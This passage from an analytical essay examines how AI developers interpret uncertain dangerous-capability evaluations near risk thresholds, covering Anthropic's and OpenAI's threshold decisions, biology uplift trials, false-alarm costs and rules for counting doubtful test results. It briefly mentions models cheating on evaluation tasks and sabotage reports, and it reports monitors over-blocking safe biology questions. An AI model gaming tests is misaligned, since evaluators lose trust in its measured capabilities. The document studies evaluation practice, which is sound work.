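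As Zinner notes, the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research. But the July version of the policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold but no existing model has, it is unclear whether that requirement applies yet.

### Inconvenient tests or poor ones?

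A suspicious reader could read each of Anthropic's decisions as making a crossing less likely or less consequential. In May 2025, Anthropic retired a test that its models had passed and kept counting a suite whose settings might have lowered their scores. When the other suites saturated, it relied more on the opinions of its own staff. When that became uncomfortable too, it replaced the threshold with one that was much harder to reach and carried weaker promises.

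In Anthropic's defence, the tests were poor proxies. Removing duplicate lines from a file is a small part of a researcher's job, and a model can do it well without being able to choose an experiment or notice that a result is wrong. Anthropic had also said in advance that a score under 0.6 on the second suite would rule out AI R&D-4, while a higher one "would require closer scrutiny", and it never promised to treat a pass as proof that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that only wanted to avoid the threshold is unlikely to have volunteered the sabotage reports or announced that its own assessments were too subjective.

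November's declaration also counts in Anthropic's favour, since an estimate of 1.9 would have allowed the company to wait. But it counts for less because METR had just published its findings and the new policy had made it much easier to admit crossing the threshold.

Anthropic was probably right to stop relying on the old tests. Its mistake was letting them become uninformative before it had good replacements, so its verdict in early 2026 depended heavily on a survey that METR considered nearly useless for the purpose. METR later thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, which is slight reassurance that relying on the survey did no great harm. But this is little help in judging whether Opus 4.6 could have done a junior researcher's job, which was the criterion for AI R&D-4.

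Anthropic could still test whether Opus 4.6 can do a new researcher's work. It could give the model and a group of new researchers the same projects, chosen from those it normally gives new researchers, and ask senior staff to judge the results without knowing who did which. If the model did as well as the people, the saturated suites' results were a real warning, but if it did much worse, Anthropic was right to drop the suites.

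Internal records would help to show the motive. If staff wrote down their doubts about a test before any model passed it, those doubts are much more convincing than ones first raised afterwards. It would also help to know whether Anthropic reran the second suite with prompts tuned for Opus 4, because a company that wants accurate results will repair the tests its models fail as well as drop the ones they pass. The full survey questions and answers for each model would show whether staff opinions changed gradually or the wording changed.

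Another check is to compare what Anthropic publishes with what it writes privately, as METR has done for some of the company's reports. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the two versions of the August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be over 2.

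METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was not false, but it made an estimate almost exactly at the threshold sound clearly below it.

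## What a false alarm costs and what a missed crossing costs

A developer whose estimate is as close to its threshold as Anthropic's was in August 2026 still has to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards. That decision depends on the estimate and on the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed crossing.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning what the developer and its users lose when strong safeguards go onto a model that doesn't need them. Let M be the cost of a missed crossing, meaning the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving them off has an expected cost of p × M. Applying them is cheaper when

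p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule favours safeguards once the probability that a model has crossed the threshold reaches 1/21, or about 5%. If a missed crossing is only five times as bad, that probability rises to about 17%. A developer that follows this rule will raise many false alarms. Among models exactly on the 5% line, about 20 in 21 have not crossed the threshold, and the rule still favours safeguards for all of them.

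M is smaller than the damage from a successful attack, because most models past a threshold may never help anyone carry one out. M also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they would stop only half the harm, M halves, and the line in the first example rises from 5% to 9%.

Nobody has reliable figures for F and M. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Regulators in other industries set such limits. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for such a strict rule, and suggest using the estimates to help set capability thresholds. The formula is still useful with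 rough numbers, because the line is at 10% or lower whenever M is at least nine times F.

### When a weak test can change the decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9. It runs a noisy new test that would flag 60% of models past the threshold and 20% of models below it, and the test flags the model. A model that has crossed is three times as likely to be flagged as one that hasn't, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%.

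The model is still probably below the threshold. But if a 17% chance that it has crossed is enough to justify safeguards, the developer should now apply them, though it had no reason to before the test.

A model that has crossed the threshold is half as likely to score low on the same test as one that hasn't (40% against 80%), so a low score reduces the probability of a crossing from 10% to 5.3%. The table shows when the test affects the decision.

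| Probability before the test | After a high score | After a low score | If M is 20 times F (line at 4.8%) | If M is 5 times F (line at 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 1.0% | The score decides | No safeguards either way |
| 10% | 25% | 5.3% | Safeguards either way | The score decides |

In two of the four cases, the test is too poor to change the decision, so the developer could have saved the money spent on it. A slightly better test would change the decision in one of them. If it caught more than 64% of crossings instead of 60%, with the same false-alarm rate, a low score would take the 10% model below the 4.8% line.

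A badly contaminated test is rarely worth running for a threshold decision. If 80% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones would score high, a high score raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 11%, and a low score reduces it from 10% to 7%.

All this assumes the developer knows the test's error rates. For a new suite it has to guess them, and a company that wants to release a model can guess a false-alarm rate high enough to discount a high score.

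### Why leaving results out is risky

If a developer excludes every result it doubts, it will tend to lose its newest and hardest tests first, because those have had the least checking. For instance, when METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it lost its results on several of its most informative long tasks.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when hard tests are scarce. Danger runs from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at 5. Each test can detect one level of danger, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If an AI system's true level is 10, the evaluator misses the crossing only if every test between 5 and 10 fails to detect it:

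chance of a miss = e^(−total detection rate between levels 5 and 10)

In the weaker of the two scenarios, the detection rate is 0.5 per level, so the total is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. When the evaluators run short of resources for hard tests, the rate above level 6 falls to 0.1, which lowers the total to 0.9 and raises the chance of a miss to about 41%. If a developer threw out every test above level 6 because it didn't trust them, the chance of a miss would be 61% by the same formula.

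In the model, the estimate settles about two levels below the truth when the detection rate is steady at 0.5, because the evaluator knows only what the tests have detected. Once the tests become sparser, the gap widens as systems improve. If systems become one level more dangerous at each time step, the evaluator notices a crossing 1.5 steps late on average, compared with half a step when the rate is four times as high. Putting nearly all the tests well above the threshold adds about another step of delay and gives little warning as systems approach it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and harder ones.

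Their numbers are illustrative, and their model assumes that tests never produce false positives, so an extra test can only help. The model shows the harm that excluding hard tests can do, but not whether it outweighs the harm from the false alarms those tests would cause.

Another reason to count doubtful results is that the company choosing what to exclude usually benefits from a low score. Bova and colleagues warn, without offering data, that developers working to a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then add tests designed to justify the dismissal. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes one suggestive case. When Anthropic reported on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said a test of laboratory knowledge was saturated and could no longer rule anything out. When it reported on Claude 4, it said its models were below that test's threshold and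 did not mention the earlier statement. This is inconsistent, but it could easily have been an oversight.

The argument about delay is the strongest of the three. In lessons published by METR (2026), an organiser of a large biology trial argues that a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. A company can tighten safeguards on a model that runs only on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) or someone has stolen them, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A false alarm is easier to reverse. When Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, for example, it said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

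### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard although it had not determined that the model required it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and then deploy them.

In the main trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times in its threat analysis, so the model passed, but the company considered the result too close to the limit to rule out a crossing.

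That reading was right, because Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on each average, and a control score of 22% instead of 25% would have put the ratio over the limit. Anthropic's other limit, at which AI help would create significant additional risk, was a ratio of 5. No model could have reached it in this trial, since five times the control score of 25% is 125%.

The remaining evidence was mixed:

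- On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score under 50% as ruling out the threshold and one over 80% as a sign that the model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the trigger of 27, but Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable.
- It beat the expert average on a virology quiz with images. So had its predecessor, so Anthropic considered the quiz saturated.
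- Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, along with critical errors that would have stopped many people.

Dropping the two tests with known problems would have removed one reassuring result and one worrying one. Anthropic mainly lacked evidence about whether a better written plan leads to more success in a laboratory. It said it was unsure about this and had funded longer studies.

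Anthropic had reasons besides test scores for activating its ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that, after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply them to its next most advanced model whether or not Anthropic had shown they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start fixing their faults early.

The protections included classifiers, separate AI models that read conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. Anthropic expected them to add "moderate" computing costs. It also offered rewards for reports of jailbreaks and put in place more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the secure systems, so that a thief would need more time to copy something as large as a model.

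### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the model as High. Its earlier models had been close to crossing the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across.

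SecureBio found that the agent was about as good as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on most tasks and better at those that required combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard questions, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it would help most if the user already had laboratory experience. The agent still gave wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

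The evidence for GPT-5 in August was weaker still. SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI said it was treating the new model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later versions that might be more capable.

OpenAI trained both models to refuse dangerous biological requests. It also added a monitor that covered all traffic, began banning users who tried to create a biological threat, and said it might report extreme cases to the police. With GPT-5, it extended these controls to developers who build products on the model. Developers might have to provide identity or payment information. OpenAI could cut off those who repeatedly sent dangerous requests and refused to label their individual users.

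OpenAI also gave novices two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. On the anthrax questions, the average score was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. On the questions about abrin, a plant toxin, the average was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without. These results are good evidence against a large effect, but the novices used a version of the product with safeguards, so the quizzes don't show that the model would have been harmless without those safeguards.

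### What a laboratory trial found later

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models' answers help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

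Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In an analysis they planned after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.35.

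AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, they scored 28% with AI and 5% without it.

The laboratory result suggests that the 2025 activations were probably false alarms, at least for practical work. The whole interval is below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. But making a weapon also involves planning and obtaining materials, which the trial did not cover, and a determined attacker might use AI better than these participants did. About 40% of them never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment failed.

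The activations could still have been right at the time. The trial's results surprised most experts and forecasters, so a well-informed person in May 2025 would probably have put the chance of a crossing well above 5%. Neither company could have waited for the results, which came nine months after Opus 4's release. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running.

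### What false alarms cost

The best evidence of harm from false alarms concerns people whose legitimate work the safeguards block. OpenAI's biology monitor had 84% recall and 65% precision on a set of difficult examples, so about a third of what it flagged was safe. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous conversations. Specialists who tried to break the safeguards also reported 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious about safe biology.

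These figures don't give the rate for ordinary users, who mostly ask easier questions. But dangerous requests are rare, so even a much more accurate monitor would mainly block innocent people. If one biology conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a monitor that caught 84% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would block more than 100 safe conversations for every dangerous one it caught.

Developers can reduce this harm by exempting researchers they have vetted, as Anthropic does. Some of the money spent on safeguards is also useful even if the alarm was false. The organiser whose lessons METR published argues that developers should build safeguards before anyone proves they are necessary, partly because early use helps them reduce wrongful refusals. Anthropic's security controls also protect a valuable model from theft, whether or not the model is dangerous.

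Checking false leads also takes staff time. METR's staff reread runs that a monitor had wrongly flagged for cheating, which is a small burden. Running a laboratory trial to settle each doubtful biology score would be a very large one.

Two other harms are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. People may stop believing alarms that keep turning out to be false. This is a serious worry for any developer using a 5% line, because nearly all of its alarms near the line will be false. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5 adds to the problem, since outsiders learn little about a model from a High rating that a company gives mainly for practice. Several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after the laboratory trial, but that is a reasonable response to new evidence and doesn't show a loss of trust.

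A company may also weaken a policy that triggers too easily. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. The timing is consistent with this concern, but Anthropic cited its competitors, not false alarms, as the reason for the change.

The measured harms of a false alarm are small compared with even a slight chance of helping someone start a pandemic. They are a good reason to make safeguards narrow and easy to remove, but a weak reason to ignore a doubtful high score in biology. The balance could be different for a threshold whose safeguards include halting development, because a false alarm would then do far more harm.

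### Claims that a model is not dangerous

Precautionary activation lets a company avoid claiming that a model is harmless. In 2025, companies were still making that claim about most of their models, and Stein-Perlman argued that the companies' published results mostly didn't support it.

OpenAI, for example, reported four biology tests for o3. By his account, the model did well on one that was close to saturation and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it still believed the model was below the High threshold. (The ProtocolQA comparison was very close. OpenAI had reported 43% for a version of o3, against 42% for the median expert, and later published a lower score after removing more contaminated results.) Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. An OpenAI model solved 70% of professional-level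 cyberattack challenges, and the company did not say what score would have worried it.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4, which it released without ASL-3 protections alongside Opus 4, supports his complaint. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, both above the 50% line for ruling out the threshold. Anthropic noted that the scores were below the 80% line, but its own rules called for more evaluation when a score fell between the two lines. It also had evidence from a trial, in which people using Sonnet 4 wrote plans that scored only 1.7 times as high as the control group's, and from Deloitte's specialists, who found the model clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, but the company was much less cautious about Sonnet 4 than about Opus 4.

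Some readers of the critique defended the companies. One argued that Anthropic's high triggers were reasonable because the tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or learn as it works, so a high score is weak evidence of how useful the model would be in practice. The laboratory trial later gave this argument some support. The same reader still thought Anthropic should explain its reasoning better and didn't understand why it had treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Another asked who decides what counts as a good test.

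Stein-Perlman accepted that the companies might have good reasons for some of their unexplained choices. He wanted each company to say how it interprets its results and what would change its mind, and he thought that explaining this should be easy. The companies' defender argued that tests are poor evidence of real danger. If so, a company that relies on them to call a model safe has even more to explain.

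## Procedures for counting uncertain results

A developer can decide how it will interpret a test result before it has one. Suppose it builds a suite of 12 new tasks and sets a trigger score of 60%. Its model attempts each task once and passes seven. Reviewers then find reasons to doubt three tasks, two that the model passed and one that it failed. Whether the model is judged to have reached the trigger score depends on the developer's rule for counting doubtful tasks.

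| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Include all 12 tasks | 7 of 12 (58%) | Below the trigger |
| Exclude all three doubtful tasks | 5 of 9 (56%) | Below the trigger |
| Exclude only the doubtful task it failed | 7 of 11 (64%) | Crossed |
| Exclude only the doubtful tasks it passed | 5 of 10 (50%) | Below the trigger |
| Compare the upper end of the 95% interval for all 12 | 85% | Cannot rule out a crossing |
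| Repair the three tasks and run them again | 5 to 8 of 12 (42% to 67%) | Crossed only if the model passes all three |

Allowing a developer to exclude tasks after the results are in invites the most manipulation. A developer that can drop any combination of the three tasks has eight options, with scores from 50% to 64%. Three of these options reach the trigger, and the developer could defend any of the eight by citing a real doubt about a task.

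### Deciding what counts

The usual remedy is preregistration, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls best practice in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators write down their experiments, draft the report of results and get both approved before they start work on the model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), argues that thresholds should likewise be agreed on during design, "not debated during evaluation".

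A developer can preregister the grounds for excluding a task and who decides, though not a list of broken tasks, because nobody has found them yet. For example, it could promise to drop a task only if two engineers who haven't seen the model's result agree that the grader would reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. This rule doesn't work when a fault is discovered only because the model wrote a correct solution and failed, since the reviewers then know the result. It also can't cover a kind of fault that nobody foresaw. In either case, the developer needs to make an exception, and should publish the reason for it and what the score would be without it.

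Evaluators need to check passed and failed runs equally for faults. The International Network's guidance tells them to read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". This works well for finding refusals and formatting errors, but it creates the bias that METR warned of in its own check. In the example, reading only the failed runs would put the score over the threshold, while reading only the passed runs would give a score of 50%. The guidance also recommends automated scanners for cheating, which can cover every run, with people checking a sample of the scanners' output. Even a balanced audit probably misses more of the faults that help a model than of those that hurt it, because nothing visibly goes wrong when a grader passes a run that should have failed.

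Tasks that evaluators used to improve the prompts shouldn't count toward the final score. The International Network suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70–80% of the suite for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen for the reported result. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, but on a new suite of 12 tasks they leave only two to four for the result, which is too few to be useful. The developer of such a small suite has to tune the prompts on other tasks.

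Reporting the score with and without the doubtful tasks takes little work, and METR already does it. In the example, the two scores are 58% and 56%, but they are close only because the model passed some of the doubtful tasks and failed others. On sound versions of those three tasks, its overall score would be 42% if it failed them all and 67% if it passed them all. Publishing this wider range shows readers that the trigger lies inside it, but the developer still needs a rule for what to do next.

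### Upper bounds and safety margins

One such rule is to compare the trigger with the upper end of the score's confidence interval instead of the score itself. The developer calculates the interval from the number of passes, the number of tasks and a confidence level, and can rule out a crossing only if the upper end is below the trigger. With seven passes out of 12, the upper end is far above the trigger, so the developer can't rule out a crossing.

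The rule is very strict on a suite this small. The model could pass at most three of the 12 tasks for the developer to conclude with 95% confidence that it is below the trigger. A model with a true success rate of 40% would pass more than three tasks 77% of the time, so the developer would usually fail to clear a model that was well below the trigger. If the model kept succeeding on 58% of tasks, the developer would need about 3,400 tasks to bring the upper end of the confidence interval under 60%.

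This gives developers a reason to build more tasks, but it also gives dishonest developers a reason to build bad tasks. Adding 20 impossible tasks would change the result to 7 of 32, with an upper bound of about 40%, and the model would count as below the threshold. An upper-bound rule therefore works only if somebody checks that the failed tasks were possible.

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies such a rule to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. It certifies an agent only if the 90% confidence upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. One agent met this limit in two simulated environments, with a bound of about 1%, but missed it in another. An agent that never fails needs only 45 trials to bring a one-sided 90% bound under 5%. That many trials are easy to run in a simple simulator, but few dangerous-capability suites have 45 independent tasks.

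*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any cap on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm so low that finding no harmful behavior is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The same arithmetic applies to capability tests. If a model failed all 12 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate would still reach 26%, so the suite could never rule out a trigger of 20%.

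A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for weak elicitation, so developers may also add a safety margin. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes emerging practice among the group's member companies. They may add a margin for better prompting techniques, treat a result as valid only for a limited time, and report error margins or confidence intervals. If a model is only slightly better than the last one, a company may be able to estimate the margin from how much elicitation improved results in earlier assessments. If the improvement is larger, the company needs to run new experiments.

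In the 12-task example, a five-point margin would put both the 58% and the 56% scores over the trigger. But the right margin differs between suites, as shown by how unevenly larger token budgets raised scores. A developer that picks the margin after seeing the score can choose whether it crosses the trigger, so the developer should fix both the margin and the trigger in advance.

### Weighting tasks instead of dropping them

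A developer can also keep a doubtful task and give it less weight. Item-response models, which testing companies developed for school exams, provide a way to do this. A common version is

chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If passing a task has nothing to do with ability, its a is close to zero. When a statistician estimates θ, each pass counts in proportion to a, so a useless task has almost no effect and nobody has to decide whether to exclude it.

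If a is 1 for the nine sound tasks and 0.3 for the three doubtful ones, a simple weighted score is (5 + 0.3 × 2) / (9 + 0.3 × 3), or 57%. This is between the scores with and without the doubtful tasks.

The weights are hard to estimate. In NIST's statistical guidance, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used a closely related family of statistical models to estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variance comes from each source. They demonstrated the method with results from 22 leading language models on three well-known question sets. A new suite that only two or three models have attempted provides far too little data to estimate a weight for each task.

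Item-response weighting can also give too much weight to the wrong tasks. If only the newest models have memorised the answer to a task, they will pass it while older models fail, and the task will appear to be very good at separating strong models from weak ones. If no model has passed a task, the method cannot show whether the task is hard or broken. It is therefore most useful for a mature suite and least useful for the new, hard tasks that cause most of the problems near a threshold. NIST offers its statistical models to evaluators in general, and using this kind of weighting for safety triggers remains a proposal.

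### Retests with a deadline

Developers already use noisy results to decide when to assess a model more closely, as with OpenAI's deep dives and Google's alerts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers may also start a fuller assessment after a set jump in scores or a set period of time, even if the model seems far from a threshold. They may deliberately set these triggers to include more models than necessary.

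In the example, the retest that takes the least work is to repair the three doubtful tasks. The model already has five passes on sound tasks and needs eight out of 12, so it has to pass all three. If it passes them at the same rate as the other nine, it has a 17% chance of doing so. The repair removes the doubt about the tasks but leaves a 12-task suite with a very wide interval.

A better retest adds new tasks. With 40 sound tasks in total, the developer could rule out the 60% trigger if the model passed 17 or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 40% would then have about a 69% chance of being cleared, up from 23% with 12 tasks.

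A retest rule needs a deadline, because otherwise a developer can leave a result unresolved until the model is on sale. It also needs a default for when the deadline passes without a clear answer. The cautious default is precautionary activation, which means the developer applies the safeguards. This gives the people who want to release the model a reason to pay for the test.

The rule must also limit the number of retests. A model with a true success rate of 65% would score below the 60% trigger on 42% of fresh 12-task suites. A developer that could try three suites and keep the lowest score would get a result below the trigger 80% of the time. Pooling the results from every suite removes this advantage.

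Developers could avoid some retests by trying new tasks on older models first. If a weak old model passes a supposedly very hard task, the task probably contains a shortcut. If an old model's results differ widely from its results on similar suites, the software may be faulty. The International Network similarly recommends that evaluators start with a few tasks, compare the results with published scores and investigate large differences. However, older models can't test the hardest tasks properly, and they may be too weak to find a loophole that the next model will exploit.

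### Four formal proposals

Irregular's method rates a model at the difficulty level where its success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. Evaluators then compare the model's levels in several skills with the sets of skills that a particular attack requires. The model counts as posing the risk if it meets every requirement in any one set, so a high score in one skill isn't enough by itself. For example, a model that can only write convincing phishing emails can't attack a large company unaided.

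Because the cut-off is low, evaluators who make only a few runs can underrate a model by chance. If the model's true success rate at some level is exactly 10% and the evaluators make ten runs there, they will see no successes 35% of the time and rate the model too low. Irregular recommends repeated runs but does not set a minimum number.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links uncertain quantities by probabilities, so new evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others. The Berkeley team would use these networks to combine test scores with evidence about attackers and defences, and illustrates the approach with AI-assisted phishing.

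Such a network could handle doubtful tests better than a simple count of crossings. If four tests use the same scaffold, the network could include one node for whether it works. Four low scores would then partly count as evidence of a bad scaffold, instead of as four separate signs of safety. But somebody has to supply a probability for every link. Because there are few data on real attacks, many of these probabilities will be expert guesses, and a developer could hide a convenient judgement among them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the networks have important limitations, and they don't propose a definitive threshold.

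*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the most concrete proposal, a minimum standard that applies to every company and that outsiders can check. For hacking, the test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. Every company would use the same scaffold, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs fixed in advance. Stronger safeguards would follow if the lower end of the exact confidence interval for complete successes was above zero.

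Anterola and colleagues chose the lower end so that the verdict would not depend on "a single noisy draw", but it still can. The lower end of an exact interval is above zero after any success, and one success in ten runs gives 0.25%. In practice, their rule is "at least one success", which is defensible, but a single cheating run would trigger it.

They also give failures too much weight as evidence. They list success rates below 5% for models that failed all ten of their runs, but the exact 95% confidence interval for that result extends to 31%. A model with a real chance of success could easily fail to set off the trigger. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, which gives an interval from 3% to 56%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time.

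The same proposal is much more cautious about biology. Experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances at each stage, and a computer would simulate many combinations of those estimates. The safeguards would apply if more than 10% of the simulations showed an improvement above a preset figure, such as double. Unlike the hacking rule, which in effect requires evidence that a model is above the threshold, the biology rule requires evidence that it is below. Anterola and colleagues say the necessary expert estimates don't exist yet, so nobody could apply the biology rule today.

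One proposal for AI research is to act when a company's models have improved at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for at least three months. By its calculation, Claude Mythos Preview improved at 43.6 points a year on a combined index of benchmarks, compared with 16.4 before, a ratio of 2.7. The proposal gives no uncertainty interval for this ratio. The omission matters little at 2.7 because the limit is five, but it would matter a lot at 4.8.

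The fourth proposal addresses the assumptions behind a test instead of its score. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to publish and defend these assumptions. For an existing model, a developer would have to show that it had considered all the relevant threats, that a model which fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous ones, and that testers had drawn out the model's abilities. Outside experts would review the case, and development would stop if the justification was inadequate.

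In the 12-task example, the developer would have to explain why a model that scores under 60% is not dangerous before anyone argued about a score of 58% or 56%. Publishing these assumptions would be useful even without the halt. The halt is much harder to accept, because Barnett and Thiergart themselves believe that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative. Taken literally, their rule could stop most frontier development whatever the scores were.

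### What the law requires

The most detailed public rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them whether or not they sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

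Signatories to the European code must define levels of risk in advance, justify them, and carry out a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that assessment must include a safety margin to account for gaps and limitations in the model evaluations. Most company frameworks leave such a margin optional.

An appendix sets requirements for the quality of the tests. The International Network summarises the main ones as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the model rather than a fault in the test, and external validity if it carries over to real conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what likely attackers could do. According to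 the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), independent outside evaluators must also assess the model unless it is demonstrably as safe as an earlier model or the company can't find any evaluators after a reasonable effort.

A broken task lacks internal validity, so a signatory can't accept its score as it stands. But these requirements don't specify whether the company should drop the task, repair it or give it less weight. The code also exempts quick tests run during development from the appendix. This is a sensible way to keep them easy to run, though a company can use their results to decide whether to look more closely before the compulsory assessment.

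More specific advice is available but voluntary. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers practices for each stage from design to documentation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft US guidance until March 2026. The International Network's document does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to agent tests.

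US state laws mostly leave the quality of tests to the developers. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. A developer whose framework has no rule about doubtful tasks can therefore drop them without breaking it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits will reveal more about doubtful results if the auditors can examine individual runs rather than only the company's written procedures.
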